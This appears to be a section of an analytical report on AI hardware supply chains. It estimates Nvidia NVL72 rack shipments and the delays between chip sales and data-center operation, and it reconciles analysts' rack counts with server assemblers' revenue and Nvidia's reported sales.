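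The three companies' numbers are also forecasts made halfway through the quarter, and Foxconn's looks low. At its April rate, Foxconn would have made 11,100 racks, which would raise the corrected total by 1,200 to 1,400. Removing duplicates doesn't correct errors in the original estimates.

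## The delay between a chip sale, a rack shipment and a working data center

An accelerator that Nvidia sells in April may start running in a data center in May or not until autumn. Sales and shipment figures don't show when it starts, and companies rarely disclose how long a GPU takes to go from sale to rack shipment to operation. Most of the available figures for these delays either come from plans for a new product or have to be worked out from companies' accounts.

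### How long each step takes

The first interval runs from Nvidia's sale of a board to a finished compute tray. Assembly takes very little of this time. Jensen Huang said that even a Blackwell tray took only about two hours to assemble. The board probably spends more time waiting for other parts or for a place on the assembly line. In *NVIDIA GB300 To Feature Enhanced Specifications* (2025), TrendForce expected both GB300 chips and trays to be in production by May 2025, which suggests a gap of weeks.

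In the same forecast, shipments of complete GB300 racks grow from July to September, two to four months after the trays. TrendForce expected ODMs to need extra time for testing and customer approval of the new machine. A rack from an established production line should take less time. Kao and colleagues at Morgan Stanley acknowledged this delay when they warned that their rack counts probably exceeded deliveries, but they didn't estimate its length.

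Dell's accounts allow a rough estimate of the time from shipment to a booked sale. In the quarter to January 2026, Dell shipped $9.5 billion of AI servers and booked $8.95 billion of revenue from them. The difference equals about five days of shipments. If Dell shipped more than usual in the last week of January, the true interval was shorter. The estimate could also understate delivery time, because under some contracts the seller books the sale when the goods leave the factory. A rack sent across an ocean by ship would take weeks to arrive.

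The last interval, from delivery to power-on, varies most. Dell says it sets up a rack within six hours of delivery, but the customer still has to connect it to neighboring racks, test the cluster and accept it. If the building has no power yet, the rack could sit unused for months.

| Interval | Best available duration | Basis | Public figure at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale to compute tray | Probably weeks | TrendForce's plan for the GB300 | Analysts' rack-equivalents; the ODM's monthly sales, if it sells the tray |
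| Tray to tested rack | 2–4 months for a new product | The same plan | Analysts' rack estimates, roughly |
| Rack shipment to delivery | About 5 days at Dell | Shipments minus revenue | ODMs' monthly sales; Dell's quarterly AI revenue |
| Delivery to power-on | 6 hours for Dell's setup; unknown for acceptance and power | Dell's statement | None |

Nvidia records data center revenue at the start of the first interval, but some waiting happens earlier, while goods are in its inventory. Its inventories of $31.6 billion in late July 2026 equaled about four months of its cost of sales, based on its reported revenue and gross margin for that quarter. Finished goods alone were $9.2 billion in April, closer to six weeks' worth.

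### The stock in transit

The number of racks that have been sold but aren't yet working follows from a simple formula:

stock in transit = monthly flow × months of delay.

Morgan Stanley estimated output of 8,300 racks in April 2026. If each rack took two months to go from chip sale to power-on, about 16,600 racks' worth of GPUs would be sold but not yet running at any time. That is 1.2 million GPUs, in racks worth about $66 billion at the bank's price for a GB300 rack. The two-month delay is illustrative and probably too short for a new product.

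The stock grows with output even if no single rack takes longer. The table applies the formula to three of the bank's monthly estimates.

| Month | Racks per month | In transit with a 2-month delay | In transit with a 4-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1,500 | 3,000 racks (0.2 million GPUs) | 6,000 racks (0.4 million GPUs) |
| November 2025 | 5,500 | 11,000 racks (0.8 million GPUs) | 22,000 racks (1.6 million GPUs) |
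| April 2026 | 8,300 | 16,600 racks (1.2 million GPUs) | 33,200 racks (2.4 million GPUs) |

With a constant two-month delay, the gap between GPUs sold and GPUs in use widened by 400,000 from November to April. An analyst who saw only the wider gap might wrongly conclude that data centers were taking longer to put GPUs into use.

The formula is exact only when output is steady. When output is growing, it overstates the stock, and the error increases with the length of the delay. Adding up the output of each month within the delay is more accurate. October and November 2025 together come to 9,800 racks, while the formula gives 11,000. The right-hand column is therefore a maximum for the first two rows.

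Growth also raises the share of racks that aren't yet running. Morgan Stanley's total for 2025 is 29,000 racks. If December's output matched November's, factories made 11,000 of them in the last two months of the year. With a two-month delay, 38 percent of the year's racks would then not have been working on 31 December. If factories had made the same 29,000 racks at an even pace, the share would have been 17 percent.

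A longer delay adds to the stock of waiting racks much faster than growth in shipments does. At April's rate, one extra month of delay would leave another 8,300 racks, or about 600,000 GPUs, waiting. Estimates of electricity use or available computing power should therefore be based on earlier shipments. If racks start working two months after shipment, those working at the end of June are the ones that left the factories by the end of April.

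### The GB200 delay

In late 2024 Nvidia's first NVL72 racks were behind schedule, although their GPUs were on time. SemiAnalysis put the rack's power density at about 125 kilowatts, while most data centers were built for 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack. It listed problems with power delivery, overheating and the supply of water-cooling parts.

The Information reported, according to Data Center Dynamics, that linking so many GPUs had made them overheat, which reduced the servers' performance and reliability. Nvidia employees said the 36-GPU version had similar problems, so choosing the smaller cabinet would not have avoided the delay. Many customers expected their racks in the first half of 2025 and worried that suppliers would miss that date while the designs were still changing.

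In early December 2024, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment* (2024) warned that rack shipments could be delayed until the second and third quarters of 2025. Later that month, TrendForce said Blackwell chip production was "progressing largely as expected", with limited chip shipments in the fourth quarter and a gradual rise from January. But it expected rack shipments to peak in the second and third quarters. It attributed the delay to the rack's fast connections and its heat output of 140 kilowatts, about twice that of a rack of older HGX servers.

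Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* summarizes the Financial Times' May 2025 interviews with suppliers' engineers. The engineers had spent several months working on overheating, cooling system leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. One said that testing had revealed the connection problems and that suppliers had worked on them with Nvidia two or three months earlier. Nvidia's Taiwanese partners said shipments had begun at the end of the first quarter.

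Based on those dates, a GPU that Nvidia shipped in the fourth quarter of 2024 for a GB200 rack probably waited three to six months before the rack shipped, unless it went into one of the few early racks. An analyst told the newspaper that Nvidia had not given its suppliers enough time to prepare, and that the inventory risk for the GB200 would ease in the second half of 2025. Suppliers must therefore have been holding enough parts to cause concern, but the analyst did not say how many.

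A hypothetical example shows how the chip and rack counts could diverge and then converge. It assumes that the assemblers received enough GPUs for 1,000 racks every month from January 2025. The rack figures are brokerage estimates that TweakTown published.

| Period | GPUs received, in racks | Racks shipped | Still waiting at the end, in racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
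| April 2025 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

In the first three months, chip sales would have been three times as high as rack shipments. In April, chip sales would have been a third lower than rack shipments, because the factories were using up GPUs from earlier months. Average monthly rack output would have risen 4.5-fold even though Nvidia's chip sales stayed the same. Rack shipments therefore understate chip production during a delay like this one and overstate its growth during the recovery.

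The recovery took longer than TrendForce expected. If December matched November, subtracting the known months from Morgan Stanley's annual total leaves an average of about 2,200 racks a month for May to September. November's output was about two and a half times that average, so shipments were still climbing after the third quarter. The slow start led analysts to cut their forecasts for the year, and Morgan Stanley cut its forecast by too much.

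Nvidia seems to have tried to avoid a repeat with the GB300. According to the Financial Times, it dropped a new board layout, called Cordelia, after two suppliers reported installation problems, and kept the GB200's layout, Bianca. Cordelia would have let customers replace individual GPUs, but keeping Bianca meant the factories could continue building a board they already knew how to make. That probably helps explain why output rose so quickly late in the year, when the GB300 reached volume production.

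### The change to Vera Rubin

In June 2026, suppliers told DIGITIMES that the change to the next generation, Vera Rubin, would be over by the end of that month and that shipments would rise from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). In late August they were still waiting for volume production. By November, DIGITIMES described Rubin supply as constrained (Lee and Li, 2026, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*), and Quanta didn't expect larger Rubin shipments until early 2027.

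Nvidia itself reported $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales for the quarter to 25 October, as Shilov noted. That matched its August forecast, which was about a fifth of its data center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

In Morgan Stanley's breakdown of a VR200 rack, Nvidia's GPUs, CPUs and networking chips cost $4.86 million, or about $6 million with the memory modules that the bank expects Nvidia to resell. At those prices, the $20 billion in revenue pays for the Nvidia parts of roughly 3,400 to 4,100 racks, which hold 240,000 to 300,000 GPUs. Some of those racks had shipped by mid-November, but the revenue figure doesn't show how many.

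The Japanese bank Nomura cut its Rubin forecast at the end of November. It now expects some racks due in late 2026 to ship in early 2027 because of the change of products and shortages of memory and other parts, according to 杨 (2026), *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

| Forecast | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips supplied in 2026 | 2.02 million | 1.63 million | −19% |
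| NVL72 racks in 2026, all generations | 62,000 | 60,000 | −3% |
| NVL72 racks in 2027, all generations | 66,000 | 75,000 | +14% |

The 390,000 chips that Nomura removed would fill about 5,400 racks if a "chip" is a package, or 2,700 if it is a die. Both figures exceed the 2,000 racks the bank cut from its 2026 forecast. More GB300 racks could make up part of the difference. Timing may explain another part, since many Rubin chips made in the last weeks of 2026 would not have been in finished racks by the end of the year anyway.

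Many Rubin chips could be waiting at the end of 2026. Nomura's forecast of 1.63 million would be enough for 22,600 racks at 72 packages a rack, while KGI expected only 5,000 to 10,000 Rubin racks that year. If both forecasts are right, packages for 12,600 to 17,600 racks will be outside a finished NVL72 on 31 December. If Nomura counts dies instead of packages, the range is 1,300 to 6,300 racks. These estimates are rough because some of the chips will be in Nvidia's inventories or in eight-GPU servers, and the two forecasts come from different firms and months.

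In 2024, GB200 rack shipments were held up by the rack design, although the GPUs were ready. Rubin shipments in 2026 are waiting mainly for parts, and Nomura lowered its forecast for the chips too. Rubin's cable-free trays are also easier to assemble. A parts shortage can end as soon as the parts arrive, whereas engineers needed months to find and fix the GB200's leaks and faulty connections. But memory suppliers also have to serve every other kind of server, so a memory shortage could easily last longer than a design fault.

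The first Rubin racks went from the start of mass production to power-on fairly quickly, in at most five and a half months. Mass production began in June, and some partners were already running the system by the time Nvidia published its results on 17 November, according to 杨. These early racks probably got priority for scarce parts and went to customers with buildings ready.

Nvidia's revenue is a poor measure of new racks in the second half of 2026. It has included Rubin chips since August, but some of the racks that will hold them won't appear in ODMs' sales until 2027. If ODM sales then jump, part of the increase will come from chips Nvidia sold in 2026. Postponed sales had a similar effect within Supermicro in 2025, moving revenue from one quarter to the next.

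### Racks waiting for power or buildings

Public evidence on idle hardware consists mostly of warnings. Nvidia has warned investors about shortages of data centers, energy and capital. Dell checks buyers' sites before accepting orders, which suggests that the sites are not always ready. But Dell also said that no customers had rescheduled, and neither company gave a number of idle racks.

On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company described its installed GPUs as fully utilized and named power among the constraints on growth. GPUs in warehouses or unpowered halls aren't installed, so many could be idle even if every installed GPU is in use. The two statements would both make sense if customers are short of working GPUs because they have nowhere to run some of the ones they bought.

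Such waits are plausible because the racks need so much power. The industry made 8,300 racks in April 2026. At 120 to 140 kilowatts each, they need 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment in the building. Data centers would have to open that much capacity every month, or switch off older machines, to keep the stock of waiting racks from growing.

If 8,300 racks shipped each month but data centers opened only 0.8 gigawatts of capacity, about 6,150 racks could go into service at 130 kilowatts each, and 2,150 would wait. After six months, 12,900 racks, or 930,000 GPUs, would be waiting, but the shipment figures would be the same as if every rack had gone straight into service.

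A change in who buys the racks could make this harder. Nomura expects SpaceX and xAI, together with newer cloud companies, to buy 41,000 to 45,000 of the 75,000 Nvidia racks it forecasts for 2027, or 55 to 60 percent. It estimates new demand from SpaceX and xAI alone at about 7 gigawatts, enough for roughly 32,000 to 39,000 VR200 racks if all of the power went to the racks. 杨 cautions that these plans still depend on construction, electricity and financing. If a few very large sites open late, tens of thousands of racks could be affected at once. The buyers might postpone their orders, which would lower shipments, or they might take delivery and store the racks, leaving shipments unchanged.

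Server makers' figures don't show whether racks are in storage or in use. Cloud companies' accounts are slightly more useful, because a company usually lists equipment that isn't yet in use as construction in progress and doesn't depreciate it. But that category also includes unfinished buildings, and a rise in it may mean only that the company is building more.

### Where a rack goes after it ships

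Even a rack with a known buyer and destination may end up working somewhere else. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, in an article carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). US export rules restrict the sale of these chips to China. The hardware included a GB300 NVL72 rack made by the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026).

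Gigabyte said on 30 November that it had matched the serial numbers to equipment it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte said the equipment should not have been in Shanghai and that it didn't know how the equipment got there. The company did not name the customer but believed it had since sent them further small shipments.

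The paperwork seems to have been in order when the rack left. Gigabyte called it a sample machine and said it had obtained US export permission, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). The company said it also requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers, and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. All of this comes from Gigabyte, which has an obvious interest in showing that it followed the rules.

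Sales and shipment figures could not have revealed the move. Gigabyte's revenue for the month of the sale would include the rack, and an analyst's count for 2025 would include its 72 GPUs. Both figures would still be correct, but a breakdown by country would wrongly place the GPUs in Malaysia. Bloomberg found the rack about a year after Gigabyte shipped it, because Chinese documents listed the chips' serial numbers.

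One rack is a tiny part of the 29,000 that Morgan Stanley counts for 2025, but more equipment may have taken a similar route. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise financing. Much of it was listed at the same data center. At Morgan Stanley's price, $270 million would buy at most 67 GB300 racks, or about 4,900 GPUs. The real number is probably lower, because the records also cover other equipment and restricted chips are likely to cost more in China.

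The companies behind that financing have links to a businesswoman who used to control Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies in November 2026 over the risk of diversion. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer, but AsiaOne cites shipping records in which Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit.

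The alleged diversion involves several billion dollars' worth of chips, which would matter for an estimate of China's computing power. A billion dollars would buy about 250 GB300 racks, or 18,000 GPUs. That is about 3 percent of one month's worldwide output at April's rate, well within the error of any global count.

Smaller servers are probably even harder to follow. According to AsiaOne, a Reuters investigation in 2024 showed that local resellers had supplied Chinese organizations with Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, though the resellers may have bought them before the rules tightened. A company can also use GPUs in another country over the internet, so confirming that a rack is in Malaysia doesn't show who has its computing power.

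## How well server data match each other and Nvidia's reported sales

Analysts' rack counts, the assemblers' sales and Nvidia's sales largely cover the same machines, so they should agree once the rack counts are multiplied by a price per rack. For 2026 they agree only roughly. At Morgan Stanley's prices, the racks it counts are worth about a fifth to a third more than most of the revenue figures imply. The sources agree more closely on growth rates than on levels.

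### Rack counts and the assemblers' revenue

In May 2026, Kao and colleagues expected Quanta to ship at least 7,000 racks in the second quarter. At Morgan Stanley's figure of $3.99 million per GB300 rack, 7,000 racks would bring in $28.0 billion. Quanta's total revenue that quarter was NT$1,036.6 billion, or $32.4 billion at NT$32 to the dollar. If 68 percent of that came from AI servers, as the bank estimates for all of 2026, Quanta's AI revenue was $22.0 billion, enough for only 5,500 racks.

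The same test gives similar results for Foxconn and Wistron.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Quanta | Foxconn | Wistron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks the bank expected | 7,000 | 10,000 | 4,200 |
| Value at full price | $28.0 billion | $39.9 billion | $15.1 billion |
| Company's total revenue | $32.4 billion | Under $94 billion | $28.0 billion |
| Share of revenue the racks would need | 86% | Over 42% | 54% |
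| Bank's AI share for 2026 | 68% | 32% | 35% |
| Racks that share would pay for | 5,500 | Under 7,500 | 2,700 |

Foxconn's revenue for April to June is shown as an upper limit of NT$3 trillion, because its monthly sales first passed NT$1 trillion in September 2026. Wistron's racks are sets of compute trays, valued here at $3.6 million per set.

The bank's figure of 2,100 racks barely fits within Quanta's April revenue. Those racks would account for about NT$268 billion of the month's NT$340 billion. Quanta also shipped 3.5 million notebooks, worth NT$70 billion if they averaged NT$20,000 each. That leaves less than NT$2 billion for the ordinary servers, custom-chip servers and Apple Watches that Quanta also makes. An average notebook price of NT$15,000 would still leave only NT$19 billion.

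A higher AI share in that quarter than in the full year could explain some of Quanta's gap, but 86 percent is hard to believe when notebooks make up so much of its revenue. For consignment to explain the gap, it would have to cover the GPUs in about a third of Quanta's racks, and in May the company expected its first projects to switch to consignment only in the second half of the year. Delays between production and sale also explain little, because Quanta's rack output was almost flat from March to April. The 7,000 racks were a forecast, which Quanta may have missed. At April's rate it would have shipped 6,300, which would still have to account for 78 percent of its revenue.

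The bank's rack count, its price per rack, or both are therefore probably too high for Quanta. For 7,000 racks to fit into $22.0 billion, the average rack would have to sell for $3.15 million, 21 percent below the estimated price.

The 32 percent AI share looks like the weakest of Foxconn's numbers. Foxconn's stock market value in May 2026 was $109 billion, or 0.4 times the sales Morgan Stanley expected for 2026. That implies sales of $243 billion to $312 billion, allowing for rounding. A 32 percent share would put AI server sales at $78 billion to $100 billion for the year. But the roughly 18,500 racks that Morgan Stanley attributed to Foxconn for the first half alone were worth $74 billion. Foxconn could then have sold at most 6,500 more at full price in the second half, which makes no sense for a company that expected its rack shipments to keep growing. Consignment could reconcile the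 numbers if customers owned the GPUs in about 40 percent of Foxconn's racks, but the evidence so far ties consignment at Foxconn mainly to custom chips.

### Rack counts and Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's GPUs, CPUs and networking chips make up about $3.03 million of the price of a GB300 rack. Multiplying this by the number of racks gives the revenue Nvidia should have earned from them.

Nvidia's quarters end in late January, April, July and October, one month after the calendar quarters that analysts use for racks. To align the two, the table combines one-third of the revenue from one Nvidia quarter with two-thirds of the revenue from the next. The figure for January to March 2026, for example, is a third of the revenue for the quarter to January plus two-thirds of the revenue for the quarter to April. The revenue comes from Nvidia's quarterly series, and dollar amounts are in billions.

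| Calendar quarter | NVL72 racks | Nvidia's parts in them | Nvidia's data center revenue | Parts as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 37.9 | 8% |
| Q2 2025 | 6,000* | 18.1 | 40.4 | 45% |
| Q3 2025 | 6,700* | 20.3 | 47.8 | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | 15,300* | 46.3 | 58.6 | 79% |
| Q1 2026 | 20,500* | 62.0 | 70.9 | 87% |
| Q2 2026 | 24,700* | 74.7 | 84.4 | 89% |

The rack counts combine early figures from TweakTown, autumn estimates reported by Wallstreetcn and later totals from Morgan Stanley. An asterisk marks counts that needed an assumption. These counts assume that output was spread evenly from May to September 2025 and that December 2025 matched November. The count for the first quarter of 2026 is scaled up from the roughly 12,500 racks that Foxconn and Wistron made that quarter, assuming that their 61 percent share of the industry's output in March held for the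 whole quarter.

Rack shipments account for less than a third of Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in early 2025. Nvidia reported on its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that Blackwell brought in nearly 70 percent of its data center computing revenue for February to April, or about $24 billion. At the bank's GB300 prices, that would pay for the GPUs and CPUs in 8,800 racks, but the industry had shipped no more than 2,500 by the end of April. Some of the other GPUs went into eight-GPU servers, and the rest had not yet been installed in the delayed GB200 racks. Nvidia's revenue doesn't show how many were in each group.

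By 2026, racks account for a suspiciously high share of Nvidia's computing revenue. Tom's Hardware splits Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter to January into $51.3 billion for computing and $11.0 billion for networking. For the quarter to April, Nvidia (2026) reported $60.4 billion and $14.8 billion. Combining the two quarters to estimate January to March gives computing revenue of $57.4 billion. The GPUs and CPUs in 20,500 racks would account for $55.4 billion of that, leaving only $2 billion for all eight-GPU servers, older Hopper chips and CPUs sold separately.

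Other sources put the remainder much higher. TrendForce's *NVIDIA FY1Q27 AI Server Outlook* (2026) shows rack systems rising toward 78 percent of AI server volume. The Fifth Person, an investment blog, says Grace Blackwell systems, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up two-thirds of data center revenue in the quarter to January. A third check comes from IDC's server tracker, in which Seminara and Fernandez put worldwide GPU server revenue in the first quarter at $68.9 billion. Even if all of that revenue had come from NVL72 racks, it would pay for 17,200 racks.

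| Method | NVL72 racks, January–March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's estimates, scaled to the industry | 20,500 |
| IDC's GPU server revenue ÷ price of a rack | At most 17,200 |
| 78% of Nvidia's computing revenue ÷ GPUs and CPUs per rack | 16,600 |
| Two-thirds of Nvidia's data center revenue ÷ Nvidia parts per rack | 15,600 |

None of the three lower numbers is precise. TrendForce's percentage may describe a later period or a different unit, the two-thirds figure comes from the previous quarter, and IDC's revenue may leave out GPUs that customers bought themselves. More importantly, all three use Morgan Stanley's prices, so they can only check its rack count multiplied by price, not the count alone. Its count could still be right if its prices were a fifth too high.

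Nvidia's own figures offer some support for the bank's prices. On its August 2026 call, Nvidia put its revenue opportunity at $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell systems. At 130 kilowatts each, a gigawatt runs about 7,700 racks, so this comes to $3.25 million a rack. The bank's prices for GPUs and CPUs, plus the rest of Nvidia's networking revenue spread over 20,500 racks, come to $3.36 million. Cooling would use part of the gigawatt, leaving power for fewer racks and raising Nvidia's figure per rack. The $25 billion is a round number from a sales pitch, but it makes prices a fifth below the bank's unlikely.

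That makes Morgan Stanley's rack count more suspect. KGI counts 25,000 racks for 2025, compared with Morgan Stanley's 29,000. KGI's range for 2026 is also lower, but it may start at either 60,000 or 65,000 racks, because KGI's English and Chinese notes disagree about which range is for 2026 and which is for 2027. Reducing Morgan Stanley's first-quarter estimate by the percentage gap between the two 2025 counts gives 17,700 racks, which is close to the revenue-based figures.

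Leaving out Wistron's trays would lower the count by a similar amount, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict with Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia has already been paid for the GPUs in those trays. The conflict may instead have arisen because assemblers were using up GPUs they bought in 2025. Over the 18 months to June 2026, the bank's 74,200 racks contained $225 billion of Nvidia parts, or 66 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, which is consistent with the other evidence. Stockpiled GPUs can't explain Quanta's gap, though, because Quanta books the full sale when the rack ships, regardless of when it bought the GPUs. The true first-quarter figure was probably closer to 17,000 than 20,500.

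Nvidia's revenue for August to October 2026 can be compared with counts of GB200 and GB300 racks only after subtracting Rubin sales. Data center revenue rose 21 percent, from $89.0 billion to $107.6 billion, but Shilov reported that $20 billion of the latter came from Rubin. Revenue from everything else therefore fell by about $1.4 billion. If GB300 output had levelled off by then, as the bank's unchanged forecast for the year seems to require, an analyst counting only GB racks would have seen no growth that quarter.

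### Nvidia's statements about racks and GPUs

Nvidia told investors on 28 May 2025 that major hyperscalers were, on average, "each deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks or 72,000 Blackwell GPUs per week". That is 72 GPUs per rack, so Nvidia was counting each package as one GPU.

The claim that each hyperscaler was installing 1,000 racks a week can't be right as worded. That is about 4,300 racks a month, nearly three times what the whole industry shipped in April by the brokerage estimate. Four hyperscalers would have needed almost 12 times the industry's April shipments. Nvidia's parts for 1,000 racks a week would also cost $39 billion over a quarter, which equals its entire data center revenue for February to April.

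CIO Dive, a trade news site, took the 72,000 GPUs as the total for all large cloud providers. That total is much more plausible but still looks high. Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers in the following quarter was $24.2 billion, enough for about 610 racks a week if they had spent it all on racks. The statement may describe the best recent weeks, or include GPUs in other kinds of servers.

Three months later, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that total production was about 1,000 racks a week. If all the factories together were making that many in August, hyperscalers could not each have been installing that many in May. The August figure is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate of 4,300 racks for October, or about 970 a week. Nvidia had expected output to accelerate before October, but in the bank's estimates the next clear increase came in November, to almost 1,300 a week.

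Later statements are harder to test. Nvidia said on its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that leading AI developers and hyperscalers had each deployed "hundreds and thousands" of Blackwell GPUs, probably a transcription error for "hundreds of thousands". Applying TrendForce's buyer shares to Morgan Stanley's rack counts gives the five largest cloud companies an average of about 540,000 packages each by the end of April 2026, or 1.1 million dies. The package count fits Nvidia's phrase better, but the phrase is too vague to check a rack count.

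On its August 2026 call, Nvidia equated 4.25 gigawatts at a planned data center site in Portsmouth with about 1.5 million GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a VR200 rack, which holds 72 packages, would need 204 kilowatts if Nvidia is counting packages and 408 kilowatts if it is counting dies. The first figure is within the range for that rack and the second is about twice what it draws, so Nvidia must be counting packages here. The 2 million GPUs for Amazon that it announced on the same call are therefore probably packages too.

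Estimated NVL72 rack shipments explain only about half of the reported Blackwell power capacity. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's February 2026 call puts deployed Blackwell infrastructure at 9 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that about 35,000 NVL72 racks had left the factories by the end of January, and these would draw 4.2 to 4.9 gigawatts. Eight-GPU servers, other equipment and cooling could account for the rest.

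But at $25 billion per gigawatt, 9 gigawatts would be $225 billion of Nvidia revenue. Nvidia's data center revenue for the whole fiscal year to January 2026 was $193.7 billion, and some of that came from Hopper chips. The 9-gigawatt figure probably includes more of the building's power than the $25 billion figure does. Either way, dividing one figure by the other doesn't give a reliable number of GPUs.

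Nvidia's forecast for smaller cloud companies fits the rack estimates better. Nvidia expected these companies to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Applying TrendForce's shares to Morgan Stanley's 2026 rack estimate leaves 28,000 to 32,000 racks for buyers outside the five largest cloud companies, and those racks would draw 3.4 to 4.5 gigawatts. With cooling and other equipment added, that is close to the expected increase of 5 gigawatts. The two groups of buyers aren't identical and both figures are forecasts, so the comparison is too rough to show which of two rack counts is right if they differ by 15 percent.

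### Growth at the assemblers and at Nvidia

Quanta and the Wistron group, which includes Wiwynn, together grew about as fast as Nvidia in the first ten months of 2026. The table shows growth over the same months of 2025. The assemblers' rates come from the sales that 黃 compiled and the first-quarter growth rates reported earlier. Nvidia's revenue is again aligned with calendar months.

| 2026 | Quanta | Wistron group | The two combined | Foxconn | Nvidia's data center revenue |
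|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 67% | 144% | 99% | – | 87% |
| April–September | 115% | 83% | 98% | 40% in Q2, 46% in Q3 | 111% |
| October | 104% | 118% | 111% | 46% | 110% (August–October) |
| January–October | 100% | 100% | 100% | 41% (to November) | 104% |

Either company's sales alone would have been a poor guide. Wistron's sales grew more than twice as fast as Quanta's in the first quarter, but Quanta's grew faster over the next six months. Adding their sales together removes most of the effect of customers moving orders between the two companies.

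Adding Foxconn makes the match worse, because it contributes almost two-thirds of the three companies' combined sales and much of its revenue comes from phones. With Foxconn included, combined October sales were 64 percent higher than a year earlier. Counting only Foxconn's cloud and networking group would be better, but this is possible only for whole quarters.

Quarter-to-quarter growth matches well too. Quanta and Wistron's combined sales rose 16.7 percent from the first quarter to the second and 17.2 percent from the second to the third. Nvidia's aligned revenue rose 19.0 and 20.1 percent.

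The assemblers' sales growth matched Nvidia's in the third quarter partly by coincidence. Wiwynn, whose AI business depends mainly on Amazon's custom chips, contributed 47 percent of the assemblers' increase, while Nvidia's growth came from Rubin, which Quanta did not expect to ship in larger numbers until 2027. Higher memory prices probably added to the assemblers' sales. Currency also affects the comparison, since the two companies' combined growth in October was closer to 100 percent than 111 percent when measured in US dollars.

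IDC's figures don't fit this pattern. Seminara and Fernandez found that revenue from GPU servers grew only 24.8 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and ODMs' direct sales to customers grew 2.1 percent. Growth in direct sales was low partly because IDC counts machines made for Dell as Dell's sales, but that can't explain the growth figure for GPU servers, which covers all sellers.

IDC's number for early 2025 may be the problem. IDC's growth rate implies GPU server revenue of $55.2 billion in that quarter, 1.46 times Nvidia's data center revenue. A year later the ratio was 0.97, which is odd because servers contain many parts besides Nvidia's. Customers may have bought more of their own chips, or more of Nvidia's chips may have been waiting for assembly, but either change would have to be very large. The combined growth of Nvidia, Quanta and Wistron, which suggests a fast market,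 is therefore better evidence than IDC's growth rate, which suggests a slow one.

### Did the monthly figures give early notice?

Investors can see a full quarter of Taiwanese server makers' monthly sales shortly before Nvidia reports its results for the same months. October 2026 sales were due by 10 November, a week before Nvidia's results for August to October. August's sales came out more than nine weeks before those results, but they covered only a third of the quarter.

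Nvidia's own revenue forecasts are hard to improve on. In August 2026 it forecast $108 billion for the next quarter and reported $115.8 billion, 7 percent more. In May 2025 it forecast $45 billion and reported $46.7 billion, 4 percent more. Server makers' monthly sales would add information only if they showed how far Nvidia was going to exceed its forecast, not just that AI demand was strong.

Quanta's and Wistron's sales were a misleading guide to Nvidia's in September 2026. Quanta's sales fell 23 percent from August and Wistron's fell 17 percent, and SETN reported that Quanta's quarter had fallen short of expectations. But Nvidia's data center revenue for August to October rose 21 percent. Nvidia was selling Rubin chips for racks that the assemblers had not yet shipped, so its sales were an early sign of theirs.

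Monthly server sales also gave little help in predicting Nvidia's slowdown in mid-2025. Nvidia's data center revenue grew only 5 percent from the April quarter to the July quarter. New US export rules had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, and the company had warned in May that this would reduce its July-quarter revenue by about $8 billion. With that $8 billion, growth would have been about 25 percent. Taiwanese server makers' sales could not have predicted the change in US rules.

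Wistron's average quarterly revenue from April to September 2025 was 61 percent higher than in the first quarter, as delayed GB200 racks and their trays shipped. Nvidia's aligned revenue rose 16 percent over the same period, because Nvidia had already booked the sale of many of those chips. Wistron's sales were therefore the better signal of when GPUs reached data centers. Quanta's average rose only 3 percent, so an analyst following Quanta alone would have missed the recovery.

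Nvidia's next reported quarter will be harder to compare because it has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, 12 percent more than in the previous quarter, but revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. The usual method of combining a third of one quarter with two-thirds of the next will also need adjusting, because 14 weeks of sales don't correspond to three calendar months.

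Shen's thesis measured how share prices react to Taiwan's monthly sales, not whether those sales predict later results or demand for a particular technology. A direct test would compare unexpected changes in the assemblers' sales with how far Nvidia later beat or missed its forecast. NVL72 racks have shipped in volume only since the spring of 2025, so the test would have about six quarters of data, and the change from Blackwell to Rubin occurs in the last of those quarters.
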